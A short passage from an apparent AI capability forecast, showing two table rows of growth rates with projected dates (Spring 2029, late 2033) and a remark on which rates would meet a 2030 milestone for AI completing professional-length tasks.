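| 11 months, slow computing but steady algorithmic progress | Spring 2029 |
| 28 months, algorithms slow down with computing | Late 2033 |

Succeeding half the time at tidy software tasks is a much lower standard than doing a professional's job for a month, so the scenario itself would take longer. But only the last of these four rates would be too slow to meet the 2030 date on this measure.
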